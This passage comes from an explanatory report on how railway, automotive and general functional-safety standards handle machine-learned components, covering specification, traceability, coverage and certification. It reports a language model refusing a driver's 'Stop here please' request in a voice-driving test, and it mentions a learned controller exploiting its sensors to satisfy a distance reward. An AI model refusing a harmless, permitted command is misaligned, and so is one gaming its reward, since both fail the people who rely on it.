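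Part 5 allows suppliers to build on one another's work. In the level-crossing example, the failure calculation assumed a weekly test of the train detectors, which the detector manufacturer would state as a condition in its own safety case. The crossing's supplier must meet that condition or pass it on, here to the railway that will do the testing. If the condition is not passed on, the detectors no longer support the crossing's safety case, even if nothing is wrong with them.

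CENELEC published a new edition of EN 50129 in May 2026, with changes in areas including cybersecurity, development tools and qualification tests. It keeps a clause on the structure of the safety case. According to the standard's Estonian catalogue entry, *Railway Applications*, companies can still use the 2018 edition to show conformity with European railway law until the EU's Official Journal announces a change.

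According to Salay and Czarnecki, an ISO 26262 safety case lists the hazards and safety goals, traces the goals to the software requirements, and presents the verification and test results for those requirements. It must also include an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough, which testing the software cannot establish.

### What the evidence proves

All this work supports the claims that the software meets its requirements, at least in the cases tested or analysed, and that its developers worked rigorously.

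Neither claim is a failure rate, because testers deliberately choose awkward inputs, such as a current exactly at the limit, without regard to how often these occur on the road. A program that passes 10,000 such tests could still fail every day if the tests missed a case that arises daily. Tests drawn at random from realistic operation can support a failure rate, but the strictest levels would require an impractical number of them.

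Salay and Czarnecki call this reliance on rigour instead of measurement the safety assurance principle. According to EN 50716, nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety-related program of any real complexity is free of mistakes, particularly mistakes in its specification and design. Formal proof can show that code satisfies a specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do, but it does not show that the specification is right.

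Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software met its requirements, so checking the code against them could not have prevented either crash.

Engineers have long criticised the safety assurance principle because little evidence connects particular methods with particular failure rates. For example, EN 50716's tables require the same techniques for SIL 1 as for SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, although the permitted failure rates of neighbouring levels differ by a factor of ten. At most one of the two rates can be what those techniques typically achieve. Testing a method directly would require several teams to build the same system with and without it, then compare the failures over years of use. That would be very expensive,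 and manufacturers rarely publish the failure records that might serve instead.

Defenders of the standards reply that the software has done well in service. Railways have used computers since the 1980s to stop signallers from setting conflicting routes, and airliners have flown almost as long with computers between the pilot and the control surfaces. Accidents in which the code departed from its requirements have been rare in both industries. This record is good evidence that the whole set of practices works, including redundant hardware, cautious design, slow change and the investigation of every incident. It is much weaker evidence for any single technique in the standards' tables, or for applying the same practices to a very different kind of software.

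### Why these checks work on ordinary code

Reviews depend on readable code. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends them, and assessed which would remain usable if nobody could interpret the implementation. By weight, 26% of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs, remained usable, compared with 97% of the testing methods. With readable code but no specification, about half of each group remained usable. Testers can test a program without reading its code, but they need a specification to know what result to expect.

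Unit tests depend on small units with clear boundaries. EN 50716 defines a component by its well-defined interfaces and behaviour, and gives it a specific subset of the requirements. Verifysoft's *EN 50716 Railway Applications*, a guide from a maker of testing tools, reports that the standard strongly recommends limits on the size and complexity of functions at every level. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 also restricts component size and asks that everything within a component belong together. Clear boundaries also make changes easier to manage. When a programmer corrects one component during integration, an impact study identifies which others the change affects, and the team verifies those again. According to the IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508's software part adds requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that it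 has not broken anything.

Finally, a test result has to hold for inputs similar to the one tested. Suppose the monitor's limit at a certain speed is 40 amps, and the sensor can report 65,536 different values. The tester needs to try only two of them, one at exactly 40 amps and one just above it, because the program makes a single comparison and treats all values on the same side of the limit alike. The tester knows this from reading the code, which has no line that could treat 23.7 amps differently from 23.6.

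## Which assumptions of the two chains does a trained model break?

In 2017, Salay and colleagues went through the first edition of ISO 26262 looking for places where a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one. They found five:

- A learned component can create new hazards. If training rewards a car for keeping its distance, the car may learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is.
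- It can contain faults that programs don't have, such as gaps in the training data or an unsuitable network layout. The result is still an ordinary failure, a wrong output for some input, so the standard's failure analysis continues to apply.
- A set of examples replaces the complete specification that the standard assumes.
- One network can replace a whole software architecture, which leaves no separate units to develop and test.
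- Many of the required techniques make sense only for program code.

They counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for individual units. (The count of 83 mentioned earlier dates from a year later.) About 40% of the unit-level techniques, such as the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes, had no meaning for a learned component. Others needed adapting, such as the walkthrough, in which colleagues step through the code together. The rest worked unchanged, including tests at boundary values and fault injection, which for a network can mean breaking links or altering weights at random. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that worked unchanged belonged to the lower ASILs.

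Salay and Czarnecki followed this in 2018 with an assessment of every requirement in the software part of the standard. They discussed 14 existing requirements that need special consideration for learned components:

| Verdict | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable, sometimes with changes | 7 | Checking the requirements, detecting and handling errors, design notations, unit testing, test environment, verifying the implementation |
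| Partly applicable | 3 | Specifying requirements and units, deriving test cases |
| Not directly applicable | 1 | Structural coverage |
| Generally not applicable | 3 | Choice of programming language, coding guidelines, design principles for source code |

They also proposed 12 new requirements, mostly about data, training and the choice of model. The first is that if engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they must meet it with programmed software rather than a trained model. Engineers can completely specify "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because laser and radar sensors with ordinary signal processing can do the job, but not "Detect pedestrians within 10 metres".

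The unit-testing requirement in the table is hard for a trained model to meet. Under ISO 26262, unit tests must demonstrate the specified behaviour, so every failed test is serious. The detector in the earlier example missed 20 of the 1,000 people in its test set. In a conventional project, programmers would correct those 20 known defects before release. Engineers can retrain the detector, but they can't expect the number of misses to reach zero, so they would have to release a safety component that they know fails some of its tests.

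### Nobody can fully specify a person

Engineers can write down parts of what "person" means. Let F be the ideal detector, which answers yes or no for an object in an image. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two kinds of partial specification:

- A necessary condition N holds for every person: if F answers yes, N is true. Their example is "less than 8 feet tall".
- A sufficient condition S holds only for people: if S is true, F must answer yes. Their example is a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected.

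A complete specification would classify every object correctly, but these two conditions leave many objects undecided. A wheelchair user and a track worker half hidden by a signal cabinet are both people, but they fail S. A short signal post satisfies N and is not a person. Only examples can settle such cases. S is not strictly sufficient either, since a shop-window mannequin meets it. It also relies on "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "person" is.

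The training images have to fill the gap. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the specification of a learned component, and notes that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly between its training examples. A model that has learned from images of people in light rain and heavy rain should also recognise a person in moderate rain. A tester could confirm such an assumption for the steering monitor by reading one line of code, but a detector has no line of code that a tester could check in this way.

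A missing specification also affects earlier steps in the chain. According to the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the definition of a safety function depends on its specification, so a vague specification can undermine even the tolerable level of risk. For example, if a railway sets a failure target for detecting people on the track but doesn't specify whether a person lying under a blanket counts, two assessors could watch the same train and record different failure rates.

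### Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) describe three problems with applying the aviation software standard DO-178C to a neural network, which they call the traceability, coverage and verification issues. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) find the same problems under the railway standard EN 50716.

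In the steering monitor, a reviewer can point to `excesses >= 3` and name the requirement it implements. The training algorithm sets all of a pedestrian detector's weights together, so an engineer can't pick out the ones that implement "detect children" or show that a particular weight serves any requirement.

DO-178C allows data files that change a program's behaviour, but developers must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. The same would apply to a model's weights if they were treated as configuration data. A surveyor can check the track gradients in a train protection system against the track, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider the equivalent check impossible for a large network.

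Some requirements on the detector remain traceable. Thomas and Conrad note that engineers can follow the usual methods for the computer it runs on and the program that does the arithmetic. For the perception task itself, they suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as "a person on a level crossing at dusk in rain". Engineers can then link each set to the training images that represent it and the tests that check it. This lets an assessor trace a requirement to the data, but not to the weights. Thomas and Conrad hope that methods for explaining a network's output could extend traceability to parts of the network.

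### One picture runs all the code

The main calculation in a simple neural network looks roughly like this, where a neuron is one unit of the network and its bias is another number set in training:

```
1  for each neuron:
2      total = bias[neuron]
3      for each input:
4          total = total + weight[neuron][input] * value[input]
5      if total < 0:
6          total = 0
7      output[neuron] = total
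```

A test set can achieve full code coverage without including a person, because a single photograph of an empty track runs every line. With thousands of neurons, some totals will almost certainly be negative and others not, so the decision in line 5 comes out both ways and branch coverage is also complete. Each decision contains only one condition, so the photograph also achieves MC/DC, the strictest of the usual coverage measures.

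Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. A developer can therefore meet the coverage requirement and learn almost nothing. In ordinary software, the structure of the code partly corresponds to the structure of the problem, so an untested branch often points to an untested situation. According to the report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence. Researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of lines, but Thomas and Conrad find none that is universally accepted.

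DO-178C also requires a check that the tests cover all the requirements. Engineers can still confirm this for the requirements they wrote down, but not for any further rules the model has learned from its examples, because they don't know what those rules are.

### Nobody can review the model by reading it

A reviewer can read the seven lines above and confirm that they multiply and add correctly, but this establishes nothing about people on a track. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that traditional reviews cannot check a trained model for accuracy or consistency, although tests can support some of the same verification objectives.

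The loss matters even without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everybody is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer who could follow the model's reasoning would recognise bad logic. The National Academies give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector might likewise rely on zebra crossings. If nearly every pedestrian in the test set is on one, the detector will score well and then miss someone crossing elsewhere. Salay and Czarnecki therefore add a requirement to establish why the component passed or failed a test.

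The report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards adds three more difficulties. One is that engineers cannot separate a model's behaviour into parts. In a conventional system, they can test the countermeasure for each risk separately. Suppose a detector misses wheelchair users, and the team adds 5,000 pictures of them to the training data. Retraining can change any of the weights, so the new detector may find wheelchair users but miss more children with umbrellas. The usual impact study after a software change cannot narrow down which behaviours were affected, so the team has to repeat all the tests.

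A model's output can also look random even though the calculation is deterministic. The detector may find a cyclist in one video frame and miss her in the next because a shadow has moved slightly. Nobody could have predicted in which frame that would happen.

Finally, operating conditions change after the training data is collected. For example, electric scooters appear on the streets, or a railway changes the colour of its track workers' clothing. The detector is the same, but its test results come from conditions that no longer exist. Retraining may restore its performance, but the detector must then be verified again.

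### What is impossible, and what is only expensive

With present methods, engineers cannot write a complete specification of a person in terms of pixels or trace individual weights in a large network to requirements. More money would not solve either problem, and it would not make statement or branch coverage informative, since both are already easy to achieve.

Much of the remaining work is expensive but possible with existing methods. A team can collect images for every listed combination of weather, light and clothing, check the labels, record where each image came from, and rerun the full test set after every retraining. How much of this work is enough is a separate question.

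The National Academies state that existing formal proof methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so developers must rely on testing. Small networks can be formally verified, however. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified four networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The smallest had 5,152 neurons of the kind shown in the code above, and the largest had 101,888.

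For each position on the road, they took a clear image and a matching one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

Their program used the network's weights to calculate limits on how far the steering could drift for every value of s at once. On one road this covered 133 positions in minutes on a single graphics processor. Testing ten strengths of fog at each position, in every combination, would take 10¹³³ runs. They also found that a network could pass a check of only the conditions they had captured, even though its worst behaviour occurred at an intermediate strength.

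This answers the objection that testing leaves gaps between test cases. But the guarantee covers only blends of two simulated images, and a real fog bank or an unfamiliar vehicle may look like neither. Ghalan and colleagues consider such proofs to be limited mainly by the description of the disturbance, not by the mathematics.

How much these obstacles matter also depends on the integrity level. DO-178C grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network can meet every objective for Level D. They treat the trained model as the detailed design, which the standard doesn't require developers to trace or verify at Level D, so the network can comply even though it is no easier to understand.

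### Is conventional software specified any better?

Conventional software often has an incomplete or mistaken specification too, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that much of what engineers blame on machine learning comes from the open world the vehicle has to drive in. The group, which includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and Deutsche Bahn, is responding to safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan "Machine Learning breaks the Vee".

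Their example is an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The developers never specified how the car should treat areas it cannot see, so it drives too fast to stop. A team that programmed every line by hand would have made the same mistake. Once the developers notice the gap, they can add hidden areas to the specification and require the car to respond to them. The choice of technology matters only after that, because if the car uses learned perception, its training data may also need labels for hidden areas.

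Nolte and colleagues still list problems specific to AI. Developers have to show that the data contain the right labels in suitable proportions and cover the intended inputs. They also have to deal with models that have too many parameters to understand and whose output can change sharply after a slight change in the input.

The dissent is right about the top of the chain. Engineers who replaced a neural network with handwritten code would still have to decide how to treat hidden pedestrians and define what counts as a pedestrian. The dissent is less convincing lower down. When a conventional specification is incomplete, engineers can still verify the part they did write, and they can usually correct a fault in one place without disturbing the rest. They lose both advantages with a trained model. In terms of the earlier formula, an open world makes the conditions C hard to know, while using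 a learned component also makes it hard to state the component's requirement r or to show that the component meets it.

### When one network drives the car

In the example so far, the detector passes a list of boxes to conventional software, which decides whether to brake. Engineers can set a requirement for that list, for example that a person within 50 metres must appear in it within half a second. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into steering commands or a planned path, without necessarily producing such a list.

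In 2017, Salay and colleagues concluded that the unit level of the V no longer exists in an end-to-end design, such as a network that steers from raw camera images. Even if researchers found a region of the network that behaves like a lane detector, training on slightly different data could rearrange it. They recommended that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use.

Developers have continued in that direction anyway. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys models that turn images and language into driving actions, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) describes how these models combine perception, reasoning and action in a single framework. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the public evidence for the safety of end-to-end systems still consists mainly of benchmark results.

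Allocation therefore assigns one component every safety goal that its output can violate, along with the highest ASIL among them. Engineers cannot lower that ASIL by decomposition inside the network, because decomposition requires two independent elements and the network is only one.

They can still place a requirement on the network's output. Ghalan and colleagues derived one for keeping a car in its lane. If a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v with a small, constant steering error Δδ (in radians), then after T seconds it has moved sideways by about

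y = v² × T² × Δδ / (2L).

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. At about 9 metres per second, the calculated permissible steering error is 1.2% of the maximum angle, or 0.84 degrees. This limit is for an error that lasts about 1.85 seconds, a duration fitted to simulated driving on one road.

That is a proper safety requirement, with a number derived from the hazard. It can be written because the correct position in a lane is easy to define. For avoiding pedestrians, the permissible steering depends on whether a pedestrian is present, so the specification is again missing.

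Some end-to-end models do provide intermediate outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses one called TransFuser++, which passes its obstacle detections and lane estimates to a separate safety layer. Engineers can monitor these outputs, but they can't assume that the network uses the detections to steer, so a correct box around a pedestrian is weak evidence that the car will avoid her. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes learned modules with interpretable interfaces between them, which would restore some places to attach requirements. However, it predicts that the current practice of assuring modules separately will reach its limits in fully autonomous driving.

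### Models that the vehicle maker did not train

A vehicle maker that trains its own detector can at least inspect the data and change the training. It loses that control when it buys a general-purpose language model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines this case. The vehicle maker has to show that the model is safe in a particular car, although another company chose the data and training methods with no particular car in mind.

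Conventional suppliers also keep secrets, but the maker of a train detector works to a requirement derived from the railway's hazard analysis, while the developer of a general-purpose model has received no such requirement.

Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that converts a driver's speech into text and asks a language model to choose a driving command. They spoke 30 standard requests to each of four models. The fastest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres. The slowest single response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds. The models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of requests. Agreement does not measure correctness, because the rule's choices were sometimes doubtful. For example, it chose a lane change when the driver asked to speed up.

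In one unambiguous failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. Refusing is a reasonable precaution in a public chatbot, but here it disabled a safety function. Thirty requests are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Feakins and colleagues offer the result only as proof that it can happen.

Faster models would fix the delay but not the vehicle maker's lack of access. The vehicle maker can choose between models, test them in the car, monitor their output and write instructions for them. If it finds a dangerous response, it often cannot investigate the cause in the training data, and further training can have unintended side effects. It can write "stop when the driver asks" as a requirement on the model, but the company that trained the model never agreed to meet it.

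## What do the standards now say about learned components?

None of the standards covered here bans machine learning. The current edition of IEC 61508 has no rule for trained models, the railway software standard discourages them, and a recent companion to ISO 26262 regulates them. Where a standard has no rule for them, a supplier has to persuade each assessor from scratch.

### IEC 61508: a table row that people often misread

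The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of techniques for software architecture. It makes no recommendation on this technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The row concerns AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a running system, using rules that developers can derive from the specification. That fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s better than a trained pedestrian detector, although people sometimes cite the row as a ban on neural networks. In both IEC 61508 and EN 50716, "not recommended" also falls short of a ban.

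The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades. It was written for systems that rearrange themselves after a fault, but the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted also applies it to a robot that keeps adjusting its weights as it works.

Neither row covers a detector with fixed weights. The detector is still software in a safety-related system, so the standard's general software requirements apply. These include specification and traceability requirements that a trained model cannot meet.

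### Classes of AI technology

The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It is a technical report, which means that it offers guidance and contains no requirements to comply with. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
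- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be.

The class depends on more than whether an algorithm learned the numbers. For example, a brake-wear formula with three learned coefficients can be Class I if engineers can check those coefficients against what they know about brakes. One product can also contain several classes. The software libraries that multiply a network's weights can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

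TR 5469 also grades how a system uses AI. The railway examples in this table are invented:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that applies the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A model that looks for signs of wear in the brakes |
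| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes part of the braking program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that advises drivers on speed |
| D | Not part of the safety function, and kept from affecting it | A passenger counter on a separate computer |

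Level C is easy to overlook. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety function has to act. If bad speed advice from an AI doubles how often a train needs its emergency brake, it also doubles the expected number of collisions, even though the brake is as reliable as before.

The class and the usage level together determine what engineers should do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
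|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Use existing standards | Add requirements suited to the case | No adequate methods known |
| D | Use existing standards | Use existing standards | Use existing standards |

Only at Level D may a model continue to learn in service.

### Where Class II ends

The boundary between Classes II and III matters most, but TR 5469 gives no measurable test for it. Its two worked examples are both at Level A1 and in Class II. One is a car's camera network. The other is a network that estimates distances from a warehouse robot's camera images so that conventional software can stop the robot when something is too close.

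Both examples use what TR 5469 calls the three-stage realization principle, which divides the work into acquiring data, extracting knowledge from it (which includes training), and processing new inputs into outputs. For each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, such as robustness, and break each property into topics. They then select methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from them. In an overall argument, they must connect these criteria to an accepted principle of tolerable risk, for example that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

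For the car, the report lists seven properties but works through only one, how to specify the data. Its suggestions include having two people label each image independently and a third person relabel a random 10%. For the robot, it works through how to verify the network's output. Engineers define a correct output, relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors, and decide in advance when testing may stop.

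In both examples, the network is in Class II because suitable methods exist. The report gives no test results showing that these methods reduce the risk enough, so a sceptical assessor could reasonably put the same networks in Class III.

### Applying the 2010 tables to AI

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 row by row. It is formally about Class I elements, but many of its comments also concern trained models:

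| Technique | Finding |
|---|---|
| Coding standards | Apply to the libraries, but very difficult for the model |
| Structural coverage | Possible for the code that describes the model, but less informative than usual |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code, hardly for a whole application |
| Limits on module size | Apply, if engineers count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
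| Probabilistic testing | Applies, if the team defines a target probability and a suitable test set |
| Certified tools | Difficult for training, but available for converting a trained model into a program that runs |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

Most of the other rows state that the technique also applies to AI. "Applicable" here often means only that somebody can carry out the technique, so the contrast with Salay and Czarnecki's less encouraging assessment of ISO 26262 may be smaller than it looks. For example, engineers can measure branch coverage on a neural network, even though a single photograph may achieve 100%.

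The annex is more persuasive on traceability. It says that "detect all pedestrians" is hard to specify, but cites existing standards for industrial safety sensors that define person detection and divide it into traceable software functions. For example, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance. This works for a machine that has to stop for anything of a certain size in its path, but doesn't help a car that has to tell a child from a post box.

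### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes under the name "software technology classes", which the IEC defined in its 2025 draft of Part 4. Under the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to Class I by itself, and to Class II only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for neural networks, but the rating would not indicate whether the network recognises a person.

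The corresponding line in the IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, instead lists Classes I, II and III together and mentions TS 22440 only in a note. Taken literally, the line means that Part 3 would cover Class III, for which there are no known adequate methods according to TR 5469. The line is garbled, so this is probably an editing mistake.

The IEC's summary of changes for the final text confirms that Part 1 clarifies its scope by software technology class, but does not repeat the condition about TS 22440. The summary for Part 3 does not mention AI. It lists a separate annex on "data driven systems", which probably covers conventional software that engineers configure with data, such as track gradients, rather than machine learning. Until the IEC publishes the new edition, the 2025 draft of Part 1 is the best guide to how it will treat learned components.

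If the condition remains, the treatment of Class II will depend on TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the international committees on AI and on functional safety is writing TS 22440. BSI says the project is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

In May 2024, the committee registered Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which will contain the requirements. Part 3, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026. The new IEC 61508 could therefore come out before the document its Class II rule depends on.

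One engineer described the group's direction in October 2025 in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. As the engineer described it, developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour" should have to answer questions about their requirements, version control and the evidence for their concept. The engineer also raised the opposite worry, that somebody may one day have to explain in court why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident.

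### Railways: discouraged, but not banned

EN 50716 is the strictest of these standards towards machine learning. Its predecessor, EN 50128, had a row on AI for fault correction, much like the one in IEC 61508. EN 50716 widened that row to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so it now clearly includes trained detectors:

| | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
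| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The German project safe.trAIn has tried to build the justification this grade requires, for a driverless regional train. But the standard lists no approved combination of techniques for a learned component, so persuading the assessor is entirely up to the team.

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, also titled *Railway Applications*, and gave its members until 26 June to respond. The draft adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. It changes the clauses on support tools and software architecture and expands an existing annex about AI.

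According to the Estonian catalogue entry for the amendment, *Railway Applications*, the committee did not think it could relax the rules yet because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems are at an early stage. It did want to correct misunderstandings about the table, which is meant for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to development tools. The row on machine learning therefore does not cover using a language model to draft test cases, although the standard's rules for support tools still apply. The committee also planned to give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety.

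The caution is understandable, and the amendment explains more of the difficulties, but it still doesn't specify what evidence would be enough from suppliers of learned obstacle detection.

### Cars: harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 has no table row that discourages machine learning, but its scope is a problem because it covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at night. The camera and computer work, and the program multiplies its weights correctly. If the specification required 98% recall and the detector achieves it, the miss doesn't violate the specification either, so the danger to the pedestrian falls outside the standard's scope.

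This is a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) divides these insufficiencies into two kinds. A performance limitation is a shortfall in technical ability, such as a camera that produces poor images in the dark. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as a rule that omits hidden pedestrians. Either can stay harmless until a triggering condition occurs, such as low sun or a pedestrian stepping out. ISO 21448 also covers misuse the maker could have foreseen.

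The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers first reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They then search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and road driving. Finally, they argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. The search cannot be complete, so the argument has to include an estimate of what the developers have not found.

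*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two standards can conflict. The researchers, from the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned module checks whether the car is on a motorway. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road nearby, but the module classifies it as a motorway, so the system offers to steer. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

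Under ISO 26262, a hazard rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability has a total of 6, which gives QM (quality management). In the first check under ISO 21448, any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero needs further assessment, however rarely the situation arises. The same hazard would therefore need an assessment of the remaining risk.

The QM result is uncertain. If a driver with both hands off the wheel could hardly prevent the crash, the controllability would be C3 and the grade ASIL A. The example still shows why safety work on a learned component should not end with a QM grade. Abbaspour and colleagues report that some engineers still believe a QM grade means no further safety work is needed.

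The next edition of ISO 26262 is unlikely to close the gap. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, a working draft on which comments closed in March 2026, still limits the scope to malfunctioning behaviour.

### A development cycle inside the V

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers any AI in a vehicle to which engineers may need to allocate a safety requirement, whether the AI performs the function or acts as a safety mechanism. This includes systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

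The document does not use the classes of TR 5469, but parts of it correspond to them. For example, an AI technology for which ISO 26262 alone is sufficient is in Class I.

The AI work fits inside the V as a smaller cycle:

1. The vehicle maker analyses hazards under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and passes safety requirements down to the AI system.
2. The AI team refines these into requirements on the model, including the inputs it must handle and limits on its errors.
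3. The team derives requirements for the data from these, then collects, checks and maintains the data. It links each requirement on the AI to the matching requirements on the data, in both directions.
4. The team designs and trains the model, tests it, and looks for the causes of any errors.
5. Engineers integrate the AI system into the vehicle and check that it meets the requirements from the first step.
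6. After release, the maker monitors the AI system. It must approve any modified version again before putting it back into service.

In the conventional V, a component that cannot meet its requirement has failed, but here the team may send the requirement back up for revision, as Skoglund and colleagues explain. Suppose a detector has to find pedestrians at 60 metres but manages only 40 in the dark. The vehicle maker can lower the car's maximum speed at night, add a second type of sensor, or use a redundant system. Any of these changes requires repeating the affected part of the safety analysis.

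According to Skoglund and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it. They say ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and every conventional part, including the ordinary software inside the AI system that prepares inputs for the model.

One example is a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can block the estimate. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The system did not need ISO 21448 because it has no camera or other complex sensor, but a pedestrian detector would need all three standards.

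### What comes after ISO/PAS 8800

A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard, and ISO has to replace or withdraw it within six years. ISO has begun work on the replacement, and on 7 October 2026 it registered the first part of a new ISO 8800 series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the terms and concepts for the later parts. The planned scope is undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle "due to AI errors", which avoids the argument over whether failing to detect a pedestrian counts as a malfunction.

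The responsible working group also started work on an ISO technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, in June 2026. Standards of this kind usually take several years to develop, so ISO/PAS 8800 will probably remain the main reference for car makers for some time.

### UL 4600: start from the safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman led its original drafting. It permits machine learning and sets no integrity levels of its own. It starts from the safety case and leaves the process to the manufacturer, whereas ISO 26262 prescribes a process and collects its results in a safety case.

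Most of the standard lists topics that the safety case must address, including known pitfalls. For machine learning, these include gaps in the training data and changes in the world after training. The manufacturer must address some topics without exception but may omit others if it explains why. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported. The manufacturer must also choose indicators that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicles are on the road, such as how often they brake late for pedestrians.

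This suits learned components because a team does not have to do a code review of the weights, which would not be useful. The risk is that the team assembles evidence for a conclusion it has already reached. The lists of pitfalls reduce this risk, but they cannot include pitfalls that nobody has encountered yet. UL 4600 also does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers can both comply while setting very different targets.

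### The standards side by side

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Position on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | In force since 2010 | No specific rule for trained models; discourages AI fault correction from SIL 2 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed, publication expected in early 2027 | The draft permits Class I, and Class II only with TS 22440 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Guidance only; finds no adequate methods for Class III |
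| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Will regulate AI in safety functions |
| EN 50716 | In force since 2023, draft amendment from April 2026 | Discourages it from SIL 1 upwards |
| ISO 26262, second edition | In force since 2018, next edition at working draft | No specific rule |
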